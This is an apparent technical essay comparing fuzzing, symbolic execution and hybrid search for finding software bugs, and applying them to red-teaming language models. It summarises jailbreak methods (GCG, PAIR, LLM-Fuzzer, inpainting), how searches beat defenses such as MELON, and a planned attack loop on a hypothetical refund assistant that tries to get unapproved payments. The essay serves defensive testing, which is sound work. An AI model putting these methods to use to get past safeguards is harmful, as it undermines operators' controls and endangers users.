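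Other projects suggest some of what each approach misses. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in the SQLite database that Google's researchers could not find by fuzzing. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, a system of AI agents that exploited 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities missed by Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. The agents could work out how to meet conditions that random changes to the input did not. We can't rank the two tools from this figure, because it covers only vulnerabilities that Jazzer missed. A fair ranking would also need the number of vulnerabilities that Jazzer found and Gondar missed.

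An AI that reads code can also look for faults that don't cause a crash. For example, BigSleep reported that a V8 mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

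The V8 results don't show whether fuzzing or symbolic execution works better. BigSleep uses the source code, as symbolic execution does, but its language model reads the code without turning every branch into a formula and solving it. If BigSleep finds nothing, that doesn't prove that no input can trigger a fault.

It has no close counterpart in gradient search either, because a language model's weights don't contain readable instructions. An AI could still read the ordinary software around the refund assistant. It might find a serious weakness without sending the assistant a single message, for example that the payment tool never checks for a manager's approval and relies entirely on the model to enforce the rule.

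### Gradient attacks against attacker models

Studies of attacks on language models have found evidence for both gradient search and black-box search. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with mutations suggested by a language model, and human testers. They bypassed most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Against RPO, one of the defenses, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 percent of tests, about the same as gradient search at 96 percent.

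These results don't rank the methods, because Nasr and colleagues chose an attack they thought likely to succeed against each defense and did not try to limit or equalise the computation. They wanted to know whether each defense could fail, so a strong attack was more useful than a fair comparison. Their results better show how much a search can gain by adapting to the defense. One defense, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's original request and looks for suspicious tool calls that appear in both runs. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76 percent of the time when it had no information about how the defense worked. Given that information, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

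On a selected group of tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human testers succeeded every time. A test counted as a human success if any of the more than 500 participants in a competition broke the defense. The comparison therefore shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical human tester would do better than the search, or do so for less money.

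Hong, Wu and colleagues provide a more systematic comparison in *SoK*, which they first published in October 2025 and have since rewritten. The current version tests 20 attacks on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests, and its main results use one judge. Sixteen of the attacks need only black-box access. The other four need white-box access, so they run only on the five open models.

Without a defense, the white-box attacks succeeded on an average of 42 percent of requests on the open models, compared with 37 percent for the black-box attacks. Much of this apparent success did not come from the attacks, because the open models already complied with 36 percent of the original requests. If only a change from a safe reply to a harmful one counts as a success, the average rates are 22.5 percent for white-box attacks and 21.2 percent for black-box attacks, so white-box access made little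 difference on average.

The averages also hide failures caused by the rewriting. Some black-box attacks turn a request into code, encode it or split it into pieces, and the model may not understand the result. One open model, Ministral-8B, complied with 55 percent of the original requests but only 25 percent of the rewritten ones. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the target is safe, because the attack may have confused it. If the shop tested its refund assistant with a claim of authority encoded in a way the model can't read, it would learn nothing about the approval rule.

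Not all white-box attacks use gradients. IFSJ, the strongest of the four on most of the open models, adds examples of the model answering harmful requests to the prompt. LLM-Fuzzer was the strongest black-box attack on all five models. The best white-box attack for each model had a higher success rate than LLM-Fuzzer on four of them and a lower one on the fifth. A tester might therefore gain from white-box access even if GCG performed badly.

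Small changes could reverse the group rankings. On the open models, attacks that use another language model to search for prompts led other black-box attacks by 3.9 percentage points, but trailed them by 2.0 points when LLM-Fuzzer was excluded. The choice of helper model can matter even more, as one attack succeeded on 27 percent of requests with one helper and 61 percent with another. The attacks also used unequal resources, and some recorded query counts included calls to helper models while others did not. These results are good evidence that average success depends on the particular attacks in each group, but they can't show whether gradient search achieves more for the resources it uses.

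In a smaller study, search from outside the model succeeded far more often than search using its gradients. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) tested three methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 18 harmful requests. LLM-Fuzzer broke the model on 15 of them, PAPILLON, a fuzzer that writes separate templates for each request, on four, and AttnGCG, a version of GCG, on one. AttnGCG also took the longest, at nearly six and a half hours, compared with just over three for LLM-Fuzzer.

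This is reasonable evidence that human-written templates are a low-effort place to start, but much weaker evidence against gradient search. Martignago and colleagues allowed each method 500 iterations per request. LLM-Fuzzer used them to try 500 templates and needed only one to work, while AttnGCG used them to improve one suffix, and the researchers then judged a single reply to it. The study therefore compared the best of many attempts with one attempt, as in the example of the 1 percent and 40 percent attacks. It also didn't test the original templates without mutation, so LLM-Fuzzer's search may have added little to them.

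The comparison with PAPILLON is more like-for-like, since both methods try many templates. LLM-Fuzzer spent 47 cents on model calls, against $2.70 for PAPILLON, partly because it tested each new template on all 18 requests. The PAPILLON paper had reported the opposite ranking on other models. PAPILLON's disadvantage here may come from starting without any templates, so the result could reverse again on a target that resists the known templates.

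*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports much better results for GCG. It tested several attacks on three ordinary open models and on three versions of Llama 3 8B that had extra training to resist attacks.

| Attack | How it searches | Success on ordinary models | Success on specially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients choose the tokens | 70–97% | 1–20% |
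| PAIR | An attacker model revises prompts | 25–57% | 1–14% |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to a prompt | 100% | 2–77% |
| Inpainting | A model fills in a prompt that fits a chosen reply | 100% | 88–100% |

GCG beat PAIR on five of the six models and tied on the sixth. Best-of-N beat GCG on all the ordinary models without using gradients, but it counted as successful if any of its many random attempts worked. The judge may also have inflated Best-of-N's lead, as happened in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

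Like GCG, inpainting starts with the reply the tester wants, but it then uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that might come before that reply. It needs no access to the target while writing them, because models trained on similar text tend to associate similar prompts and replies. If each prompt independently has a chance α of working, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts works is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 0.05, 50 prompts give a 92 percent chance of success.

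Inpainting's results suggest that many of the faults GCG and PAIR missed in the specially trained models were not especially rare, and that the two methods searched in the wrong places. Inpainting would be less useful for finding the refund assistant's rare token sequence, because that sequence has no natural connection with the reply it causes.

### A contest to fill a grid

A search can get a high success rate by using the same trick to break the target on many requests. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to reward variety instead by placing prompts on a grid of 625 cells. One axis measures how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical story. The other measures how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. A cell counts as failing if the search finds a prompt there whose reply scores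 above 0.5 for harm.

Munshi and colleagues gave each method 15,000 queries. The table gives their results for two open models, with the percentages of filled cells converted to counts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: filled cells | Failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: filled cells | Failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 | 217 | 0 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 |
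| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 |

MAP-Elites, which keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, found the most failing cells in both models. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells but found only half as many failures. This is some evidence that a tester who wants examples across these two kinds of behavior should use a search that explicitly looks for variety.

The GCG results are unusable. On Llama 3 8B, GCG filled 45 cells, or 7.2 percent of the grid, so it can't have found the reported 173 failing cells. On GPT-OSS-20B, it found no failures, although random prompts found three, possibly because GCG was poorly set up. If each of GCG's evaluations counted as a query, 15,000 queries would allow only 29 steps with 512 candidates each, compared with the usual 500.

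The axes also favor methods that write natural language. A string of gibberish can disable a safety rule without making the request more indirect or adding a claim of authority, so nothing in GCG's search pushes its prompts to spread across the grid. Half of MAP-Elites' mutations, by contrast, are designed to move prompts along one of the two axes, so it should fill more cells than methods that don't use the grid.

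The choice of cut-off also affects the number of failing cells. None of the methods tested on GPT-5-Mini found a failing cell, but the highest score was exactly 0.50 and the average for MAP-Elites was 0.47. With a cut-off of 0.4, much of the map would have changed from safe to failing. Before comparing these counts, a tester would need to read the replies that scored just below 0.5.

For the refund assistant, claims to be a regional director could fill several high-authority cells of the grid, although they all exploit the same fault. The rare token sequence, added to a plain request, might fill only one cell. A search that found both faults could therefore score lower than one that found only the first.

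## Combining the two kinds of search

Reaching a fault in a program can require both supplying an exact number and getting through a long loop. Suppose the pricing program did not crash on coupon 90207, but went on to run the digit loop that KLEE, Angr and Triton could not handle. A fuzzer would almost never guess the coupon, while a solver would find it at once but then get stuck in the loop's 33 million paths. Hybrid fuzzing runs both tools and passes inputs between them. When the fuzzer stops making progress, the solver supplies the coupon, and the fuzzer then tries digits, half of which trigger the fault.

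### Driller: solving only when the fuzzer is stuck

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, describe a hybrid that repeats four steps:

1. AFL fuzzes the program until a set number of mutations, proportional to the length of the input, has produced no new jump between blocks of code.
2. Driller gives a concolic engine the inputs that were the first to take some jump, or the first to run a loop a clearly different number of times.
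3. The engine follows the path of each input. Wherever a branch leads to a jump that no input has taken, it solves for an input that takes it.
4. The new inputs join AFL's queue, and fuzzing resumes.

In the third step, the engine fixes every byte of the input at its recorded value, so it follows only one path. When it reaches an untried branch, it briefly lets the bytes vary.

One of the test programs modelled electrical circuits. It first read a 32-bit number and continued only if it was 13980 or 809110. AFL got stuck after reaching 58 blocks of code, and the solver supplied both numbers. After a second round of solving, AFL found another 271 blocks by itself. A third round produced correctly coded circuit components, which AFL mutated until the program crashed, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

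Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for up to 24 hours each. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller crashed 77. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both crashed the same 13 programs, so running them separately would have crashed 71 in total. Passing inputs between them therefore crashed six more.

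AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced useful inputs for only 13 of them. On those 13, the solver's own inputs accounted for 15 percent of all the jumps that Driller found, and fuzzing from those inputs accounted for another 57 percent.

### Faster solving and better choices

Later hybrids tried to make the solver faster or use it more selectively. Yun, Lee and colleagues found in *QSYM* that the main bottleneck was the engine's slow simulation of each instruction. Even with no extra paths to explore and nothing to solve, KLEE ran programs about 3,000 times slower than normal, and Driller's engine was more than 321,000 times slower. QSYM runs most instructions directly on the processor and simulates only those that handle values derived from the input.

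QSYM also accepts partial solutions. The program `file`, which identifies file types, checks whether a certain byte is a printable character, with a value from 32 to 126, and later checks whether the same byte is 127. If the recorded input has the letter A there, the path condition for passing both checks has no solution. QSYM then ignores everything except the last condition and sets the byte to 127. The new input fails the first check and takes a different path, but it may still reach and pass the second. Many of these guesses are useless, but the fuzzer can test them quickly, discard the failures and mutate the rest.

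In *Symbolic execution with SymCC*, Poeplau and Francillon (2020) increased speed further by building the symbolic bookkeeping into the program at compile time. SymCC was on average 12 times faster than KLEE and 10 times faster than QSYM.

SAVIOR changes which inputs the solver handles first. Chen and colleagues point out that Driller and QSYM treat all inputs alike, although much of the code beyond an untried branch may contain no bugs. SAVIOR uses sanitizer checks to mark places where a bug is possible. If an input's path passes *n* untried branches, its score is

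(1/*n*) · Σ *L*ᵢ · e^(−0.05 *S*ᵢ),

where *L*ᵢ is the number of marked places that the program can reach through branch *i*, and *S*ᵢ is the number of times SAVIOR has already tried to solve for that branch. After 14 attempts, a branch counts for half as much as at the start, so the search gradually moves away from conditions it can't solve.

SAVIOR also solves for inputs that trigger a bug. In one version of `objdump`, a program that displays the contents of compiled files, adding one to a size could make it wrap around to zero. A fuzzer could easily reach the line that does this addition but would rarely pick the one size that causes the error, whereas SAVIOR's solver returned that size directly.

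| Tool | Test set | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driller | 126 contest programs, up to 24 hours each | Crashed 77 programs, against 68 for AFL |
| QSYM | The same 126 programs, five minutes each | Covered more new code than Driller on 104 and less on 18 |
| SymCC | Three real programs, 24 hours, 30 repeats | Consistently higher coverage, and two new vulnerabilities |
| SAVIOR | 11 heavily fuzzed programs, 24 hours | Found bugs 43% faster than Driller and 44% faster than QSYM |

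QSYM also found 13 new bugs in eight real programs that others had already fuzzed heavily.

### What remains under equal budgets

Some of these gains may come from extra computing power. Driller's solver had a shared pool of 64 processor cores that the fuzzing-only runs lacked. More cores would hardly have helped AFL guess a 32-bit number, but they might have produced some of the nine extra crashes.

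Yun and colleagues ran a fairer test on `libpng`, an image library, with three processes for each method. Without a valid image to start from, AFL barely got past the check at the start of the file, while QSYM covered more than 20 percent of the code. The hybrid helped most when the testers supplied few sample images or none.

In the broadest comparison, *Evaluating and Improving Hybrid Fuzzing*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues ran seven hybrids and three ordinary fuzzers five times each for 24 hours on 15 programs, with two cores per tool. QSYM had the highest average coverage of the hybrids, about 14 percent above AFL's. But AFL found 109 distinct crashes, while two of the hybrids found 107 and 105. Distinct crashes are a poor measure of distinct bugs, so these counts don't show that AFL was better, but they suggest that a hybrid's higher coverage may not lead to more bugs.

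The published rankings also changed under the new conditions. Intriguer, one of the hybrids, had beaten QSYM by 12 percent in its original paper, but QSYM led by about 4 percent when Jiang and colleagues retested the two tools on the programs that both studies used.

CoFuzz kept QSYM's fuzzer and solver but changed how the two worked together. It predicts which branches are worth solving and generates several inputs that meet the solved conditions. CoFuzz covered 16 percent more code than QSYM and found about twice as many crashes as the other hybrids. The tool's own developers ran this test, but the results suggest that the rules for exchanging inputs can matter as much as the speed of the solver.

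A fuzzer can easily waste an input the solver gives it. If its next mutation changes the coupon number, the input becomes another wrong guess. The fuzzer may also discard a useful input. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Dresel, Payer and colleagues describe a program that reads 32-bit and 64-bit files but has a bug that affects only 64-bit ones. If the fuzzer processes a valid 32-bit file first, it marks the shared code as covered. When the solver later produces a valid 64-bit file, that file may reach no new code, so the fuzzer discards it before anyone can use it to find the bug.

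Dresel and colleagues built a solver-only tool with a finer rule for deciding which inputs to keep. With this rule, the tool covered a median of about 20 percent more code than with the usual rules when it started without example inputs, but only 2 percent more when it started with a large collection of them. As with QSYM, the solver had less to add when the tool started with good examples.

### Gondar: language models in the solver's place

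In the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in 2025, automated systems searched for software vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta won with a system that included an early version of Gondar. According to the team, Gondar found seven planted vulnerabilities and three previously unknown ones. Gondar was only one part of the system, so the contest result can't show how much it contributed to the win.

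*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later measured Gondar separately, using 54 vulnerabilities from 22 Java projects. The Java fuzzer Jazzer exploited eight of them with three cores and 12 hours per target, and still only eight with 50 cores and 24 hours. The larger run never reached 25 of the vulnerable places in the code, and it reached another 21 without triggering the fault. Half of the targets reached 95 percent of their final coverage within 15 minutes, so the tester could have seen early that progress had slowed.

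Gondar adds language-model agents to the fuzzer Jazzer. One agent reads the code that leads to a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, and writes inputs to reach it. Another takes inputs that reach the operation and tries to turn them into working exploits. The agents and Jazzer run at the same time and share their inputs, including failed attempts.

In one example from the contest, a backdoor opens only if a web request contains a value with the same SHA-256 hash as the phrase "breakin the law". A fuzzer would have to guess the phrase, and a solver would have to reverse the hash. A language model can instead read the phrase in the source code and send it.

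The best version of Gondar exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities for $3,051, while the large Jazzer run cost $3,264. Removing the agent that writes exploits from a version that exploited 37 reduced the number to 18. Gondar exploited seven vulnerabilities only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. For one of these, an agent produced an archive file that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's mutations completed it.

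The team built its own benchmark. Twenty of the vulnerabilities came from the contest, and 19 were publicly known, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But the gap between 41 and eight is probably too large for that to explain fully.

### A hybrid for red-teaming

A similar loop for language models would treat each kind of failure the tester wants to provoke as a goal:

1. Attacker models work on every goal and share a pool of promising prompts.
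2. A goal counts as stalled after a fixed number of attempts with nothing new.
3. Gradient search runs only on stalled goals.
4. A language model rewrites the results in ordinary language, and both the original strings and the rewritten versions go into the pool.

The second step needs a definition of "new", because a language model has no counterpart to AFL's jumps between blocks of code. For the refund assistant, the tester could count new failure classes and new kinds of reply, such as the first time the assistant tries to use the payment tool. The number of attempts depends on how rare the events are that the tester wants to catch. An event that occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of appearing within about 3,000. Instead of fixing the number in advance, the tester could use an estimate of the discovery probability.

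The third step can miss a fault when two faults lead to the same goal. Attacker models would soon get an unapproved payment by claiming authority, so they would never stall on that goal, and gradient search would never look for the rare token sequence that also produces one. After confirming the first fault, the tester should therefore add the narrower goal of getting an unapproved payment in a conversation with no claim of authority.

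In the fourth step, the attacker model should keep the original string fixed and vary the text around it. If it rewrites the whole message freely, it will probably break the exact sequence of tokens, just as a fuzzer can corrupt a correct coupon number. The pool also needs a separate place for strings that lower the loss but don't yet cause a failure, because an ordinary success rule would discard them.

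A shop without the model's weights could give the goals its search has stalled on to a stronger attacker model that can read the assistant's instructions and the code of its payment tool. This is closer to what Gondar does and may be a sensible intermediate step even for a shop that has the weights.

Several existing systems cover parts of this design. LLM-Fuzzer has a pool of prompts. CART uses past results to decide where to search, but it favors categories where attacks have already succeeded, whereas a hybrid would use its most intensive search on categories where attacks have failed. Nasr and colleagues matched different attacks to different defenses, but they used their own judgement instead of a rule based on measuring when a search had stalled. Researchers have also trained models on suffixes that GCG found, and used language models to translate gibberish prompts into readable ones.

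None of the systems named here tests the whole loop. They don't show that the right time to switch to gradient search is when measured progress stalls, or that giving attacker models what that search finds helps them discover new classes of failure with the same resources.

### Can an attacker model learn from gibberish?

The main objection to this design is that gradient search may find odd inputs from which an attacker model can learn nothing. The winning triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge did not resemble the planted ones, and GCG's suffixes often failed on other models.

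These results don't settle the question, because the hybrid needs a different kind of transfer. A suffix has to help an attacker model find readable prompts that work on the same target model, but the suffix itself doesn't have to work on other models.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* offers some indirect support. The same repair often worked against both readable jailbreaks and GCG's suffixes, so the two may exploit a common weakness in the model. But an attacker model can't work out which words to write just from the existence of a shared weakness. And if a rewritten suffix works, the new wording alone may be the reason.

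The evidence is better for reusing gradient finds in further gradient searches, since known triggers sped up the searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

The objection applies only to the last step of the loop. If gradient search finds a string that makes the deployed refund assistant pay out, the shop has found a real fault, whether or not an attacker model can learn from it. The shop should judge gradient search by the faults it finds, and spend little on rewriting the strings until the rewrites prove useful.

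### A budget for the refund assistant

Assume again that an outside attempt uses as much compute as 20 GCG evaluations. A full gradient run then uses as much as 12,800 attempts, which is also a reasonable limit for the outside search. If the outside search succeeds within that limit, the shop doesn't need a gradient run. If it fails and the first gradient run succeeds, the two together use as much compute as 25,600 attempts, twice what the shop would have used by starting with gradient search.

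| Stage | Maximum cost, in outside attempts | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside search for any unapproved payment | 6,000 | After a confirmed payment |
| Outside search without claims of authority | 12,800 | After a confirmed payment, or 3,000 attempts with nothing new |
| Up to four gradient runs | 51,200 | After finding a string that works |
| Outside search using the returned finds | 6,000 | After 3,000 attempts with nothing new |

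The total is at most 76,000 attempts. If one message in ten claims authority, the first stage has a 95 percent chance of finding the broad fault. The second stage will almost certainly miss the token sequence, and the stall rule may end that stage after 3,000 attempts. Stopping that early saves money but could miss other faults. A fault that appears once in 12,800 attempts has a 21 percent chance of turning up in 3,000 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 12,800.

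If each gradient run has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 94 percent of the time. Four failures would suggest that the sequence doesn't exist or that partial matches don't lower the loss. In either case, the shop should stop doing runs of the same kind.

The exact split of time between the two kinds of search may not matter much. In *Combining BMC and Fuzzing Techniques for Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Concurrent Programs*, Aljaafari, Menezes and colleagues (2022) combined a fuzzer with a tool that solves for faults in runs up to a fixed length. They varied several settings, including each tool's share of the time, and found that a wide range of settings worked well. They tested ordinary software, so the shop should still check its own split on copies of the assistant with planted faults.

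To learn whether switching helped, the shop needs to know what the outside search would have found with the same money. A larger campaign with 20 stalled goals could randomly assign ten to gradient search and spend the same amount on more outside search for the other ten. If gradient search broke five of its goals and the outside search broke none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Two successes against none would be weak evidence, because chance would put both in the same group almost half the time.

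The shop can test the returned finds similarly, by running the last stage with and without them in the pool. It should run each version several times and count the confirmed failure classes in each. Counting only the failures that descend from a gradient find would exaggerate that find's value, since the attacker model might have found some of them anyway.

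## Measuring coverage inside the program or the model

In the budget for the refund assistant, a search stage can end after 3,000 attempts with nothing new. Fuzzers for ordinary software identify what is "new" by recording which code each input runs, and testers also use that record to judge whether they have tested enough. Code coverage guides a search well but is much weaker evidence that the search can stop, so a coverage measure for language models needs separate evidence for each use.

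### Steering a search and judging a test suite

Coverage is a useful guide for a fuzzer because bugs are rare. A fuzzer may run for hours without a crash, but it reaches new code often enough to identify which inputs are worth mutating, as AFL did on GNU patch. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) call coverage an excellent objective for a fuzzer, although their experiments gave reasons to doubt it as a measure of success.

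The argument for judging tests by coverage sounds just as simple, since a test can't find a bug in code it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) checked it in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They then made thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error, such as a reversed condition. A suite's score was the share of mutants that made at least one of its tests fail.

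Across suites of all sizes, coverage and this score rose together closely, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites tend to run more code and catch more errors, so size could explain both. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

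Inozemtseva and Holmes calculated a second score that ignored mutants in code the suite never ran, to measure how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches. For the database HSQLDB, suites with higher coverage tended to score lower, because some tests ran a lot of code but checked little of that code's behavior.

Stricter kinds of coverage did not help. Modified condition coverage, which requires a test for every combination of true and false conditions in a decision, ranked the test suites almost the same way as statement coverage. The suites rarely reached very high coverage, though, so the study can't show how much the last few percent matter.

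Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation between coverage and faults found is explained by suite size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) objected to the way the 2014 study grouped suites by size, and Böhme and colleagues report that Chen's group found a very strong correlation in its own experiments. Suites of the same size also differ less in coverage, which tends to lower any correlation. But even a strong correlation would only mean that suites with more coverage usually find more faults, and testers couldn't use it to choose a coverage percentage at which to stop.

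Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because it identifies code that no test has run. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find such code, not as a target.

### Ranking fuzzers by coverage

A third use of coverage, which falls between the other two, is choosing a fuzzer. If none of the candidates finds any bugs, a team may pick the one that covers the most code.

To test this practice, Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, and sorted 341,595 bug reports into 235 distinct bugs. As each fuzzer ran, its branch coverage and the number of bugs it had found had an average correlation of 0.91, but neither total can fall during a run, so the two were almost bound to rise together. The rankings of the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found had a correlation of only 0.50.

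Böhme and three other researchers have since found a likely reason. For *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. They used 2022 FuzzBench data and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs.

| Rankings compared across the two halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
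| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found in one half of the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half less well than coverage did. Bugs are so sparse there that a few finds can reorder the fuzzers. When each half was a single program, the two bug rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.07. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage had almost no advantage.

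A team choosing between fuzzers can therefore trust coverage more than the 2022 result suggested. In red-teaming too, if two attacker models each find only a handful of failure classes, the one that finds more may have been lucky. But a ranking of tools doesn't measure how many bugs remain, since even the best of ten fuzzers may have missed most of them.

### Bugs in code that tests have already run

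Running a line of code is often not enough to expose a bug in it. If a program divides an order's total by its number of items, a test with five items covers the line, but the division fails only when the number of items is zero.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using a language model to write fuzz targets, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the code under test. One function in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, already had a human-written target, and the model's new target found a vulnerability in that function. Google points out that the same code can behave differently under different flags and configurations, which line coverage doesn't record.

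Another new target exposed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, the existing targets could not have found it, however long they ran. In all, the project found 26 vulnerabilities in software already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. It also added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects, so it was still worth looking for code that nobody had fuzzed.

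Coverage also levels off long before testing stops finding bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ran fuzzers for 23 hours, the fuzzers reached most of their final branch coverage in the first 15 minutes. Their paper also cites an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. A tester who stopped at 90 percent because coverage had almost levelled off would have missed most of the bugs.

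### Neuron coverage

Almost any input runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so researchers have tried counting neurons instead. *DeepXplore* introduced the simplest version in 2017. For a set of tests *T* and a network with a set of neurons *N*, neuron coverage is

NC(*T*) = |{ *n* ∈ *N* : *v*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T* }| / |*N*|,

where *v*(*n*, *x*) is the value of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. In words, it is the share of neurons that at least one test has pushed above the threshold.

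Suppose the refund assistant had only four neurons, and three messages gave them these values:

| Message | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite request for 150 dollars | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| The same request from a "regional director" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The same request with "approval by telephone" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first message covers *n*₁ and *n*₃, and the second adds *n*₂, bringing coverage to 75 percent. With a threshold of 0.25, coverage is 100 percent, and with 0.75 it is 25 percent. The third message adds nothing at any of these thresholds. A search that kept only messages that added coverage would discard it, even if it had come closest to producing a payment.

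NLC, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, avoids the threshold by measuring how the neurons in each layer vary together:

NLC(*T*) = Σ (over layers) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|.

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive if the values of two neurons tend to rise and fall together across the tests and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. A set of tests gets a high score if it makes the values in each layer vary widely.

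Unlike code coverage, this score can fall when the tester adds a test. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give them the values (0, 0) and (1, 1). All four covariances are 0.25, so the score is 1. A third test with the values (0.5, 0.5), midway between the first two, lowers the score to 0.67.

A variant called NLC+ skips any test that would reduce the spread, but this means the same three tests can get different scores depending on their order. If the middle test comes last, NLC+ skips it and the score stays at 1. If it comes second, it increases the spread at that point, so NLC+ keeps it and the final score is 0.67.

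### Why an active neuron is not like an executed branch

If no test has taken a branch, the code behind it may never have run, in which case the tests can't have exposed a bug there. A programmer can read the branch's condition and write a test that meets it.

The model computes an inactive neuron's value on every run, so the neuron doesn't leave this kind of gap. A value of 0.3 can affect the next layer whether the tester sets the threshold at 0.25 or 0.5. The tester also has no readable condition that shows which message would activate the neuron, or whether the neuron has anything to do with refunds.

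A fault can also depend on a combination of neuron values. Suppose the four-neuron assistant breaks its rule only when *n*₁ is above 0.8 and *n*₂ is below 0.05. At a threshold of 0.25, the three messages cover every neuron, but none of them produces that combination. Branch coverage can miss combinations too, as in the pricing program, but it at least guarantees that each piece of code has run.

Several researchers soon questioned whether neuron coverage had much to do with faults. Dong and colleagues stated their finding in the title of their 2019 paper, *There Is Limited Correlation Between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Many early experiments also had a flaw similar to the suite-size problem in ordinary software. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers added adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make the model err,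 and saw coverage rise. But adding any new inputs can raise coverage, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

### Seven criteria on language models

Ren and colleagues separated these two effects in a study of seven coverage criteria. They describe six language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, and their main tables cover BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The six tasks were classifying news stories, judging whether a review was positive, deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, translating, and summarizing.

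For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and altered them. Some changes were harmless, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow". Others caused errors. For example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" in a question made the model wrongly judge two questions to be equivalent. If neuron coverage responds to errors, it should rise more with the changes that cause them.

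Coverage rose only slightly more with the harmful changes than with the harmless ones. In decoder-only models such as Llama 2, coverage under the NBC criterion rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Across all the criteria, Ren and colleagues put the additional coverage from errors at 0.32 percent, though they also give an average of 0.28 percent, and the coverage changes in their table average about 0.2 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the criteria do respond to errors, but far too weakly to separate failures from ordinary variation.

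The criteria were better at measuring variety. In one check, Ren and colleagues slightly altered a small sample of the original inputs to make two sets of near-copies, one the same size as the original set and one larger. A criterion passed if it scored the original set highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. In a second check, a criterion had to score 5,000 inputs from one category above 2,500 from that category, and an even mix of two categories above both.

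| Criterion | What it measures | Variety check | Category check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | Neurons above a threshold | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| KMNC | Parts of each neuron's usual range that the tests reach | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| NBC | Values above or below the usual range | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SNAC | Values above the usual range | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC and NLC+ | Spread of values within each layer | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
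| CC | Causal links between neurons that the tests reveal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | | 26 of 33 | 30 of 33 |

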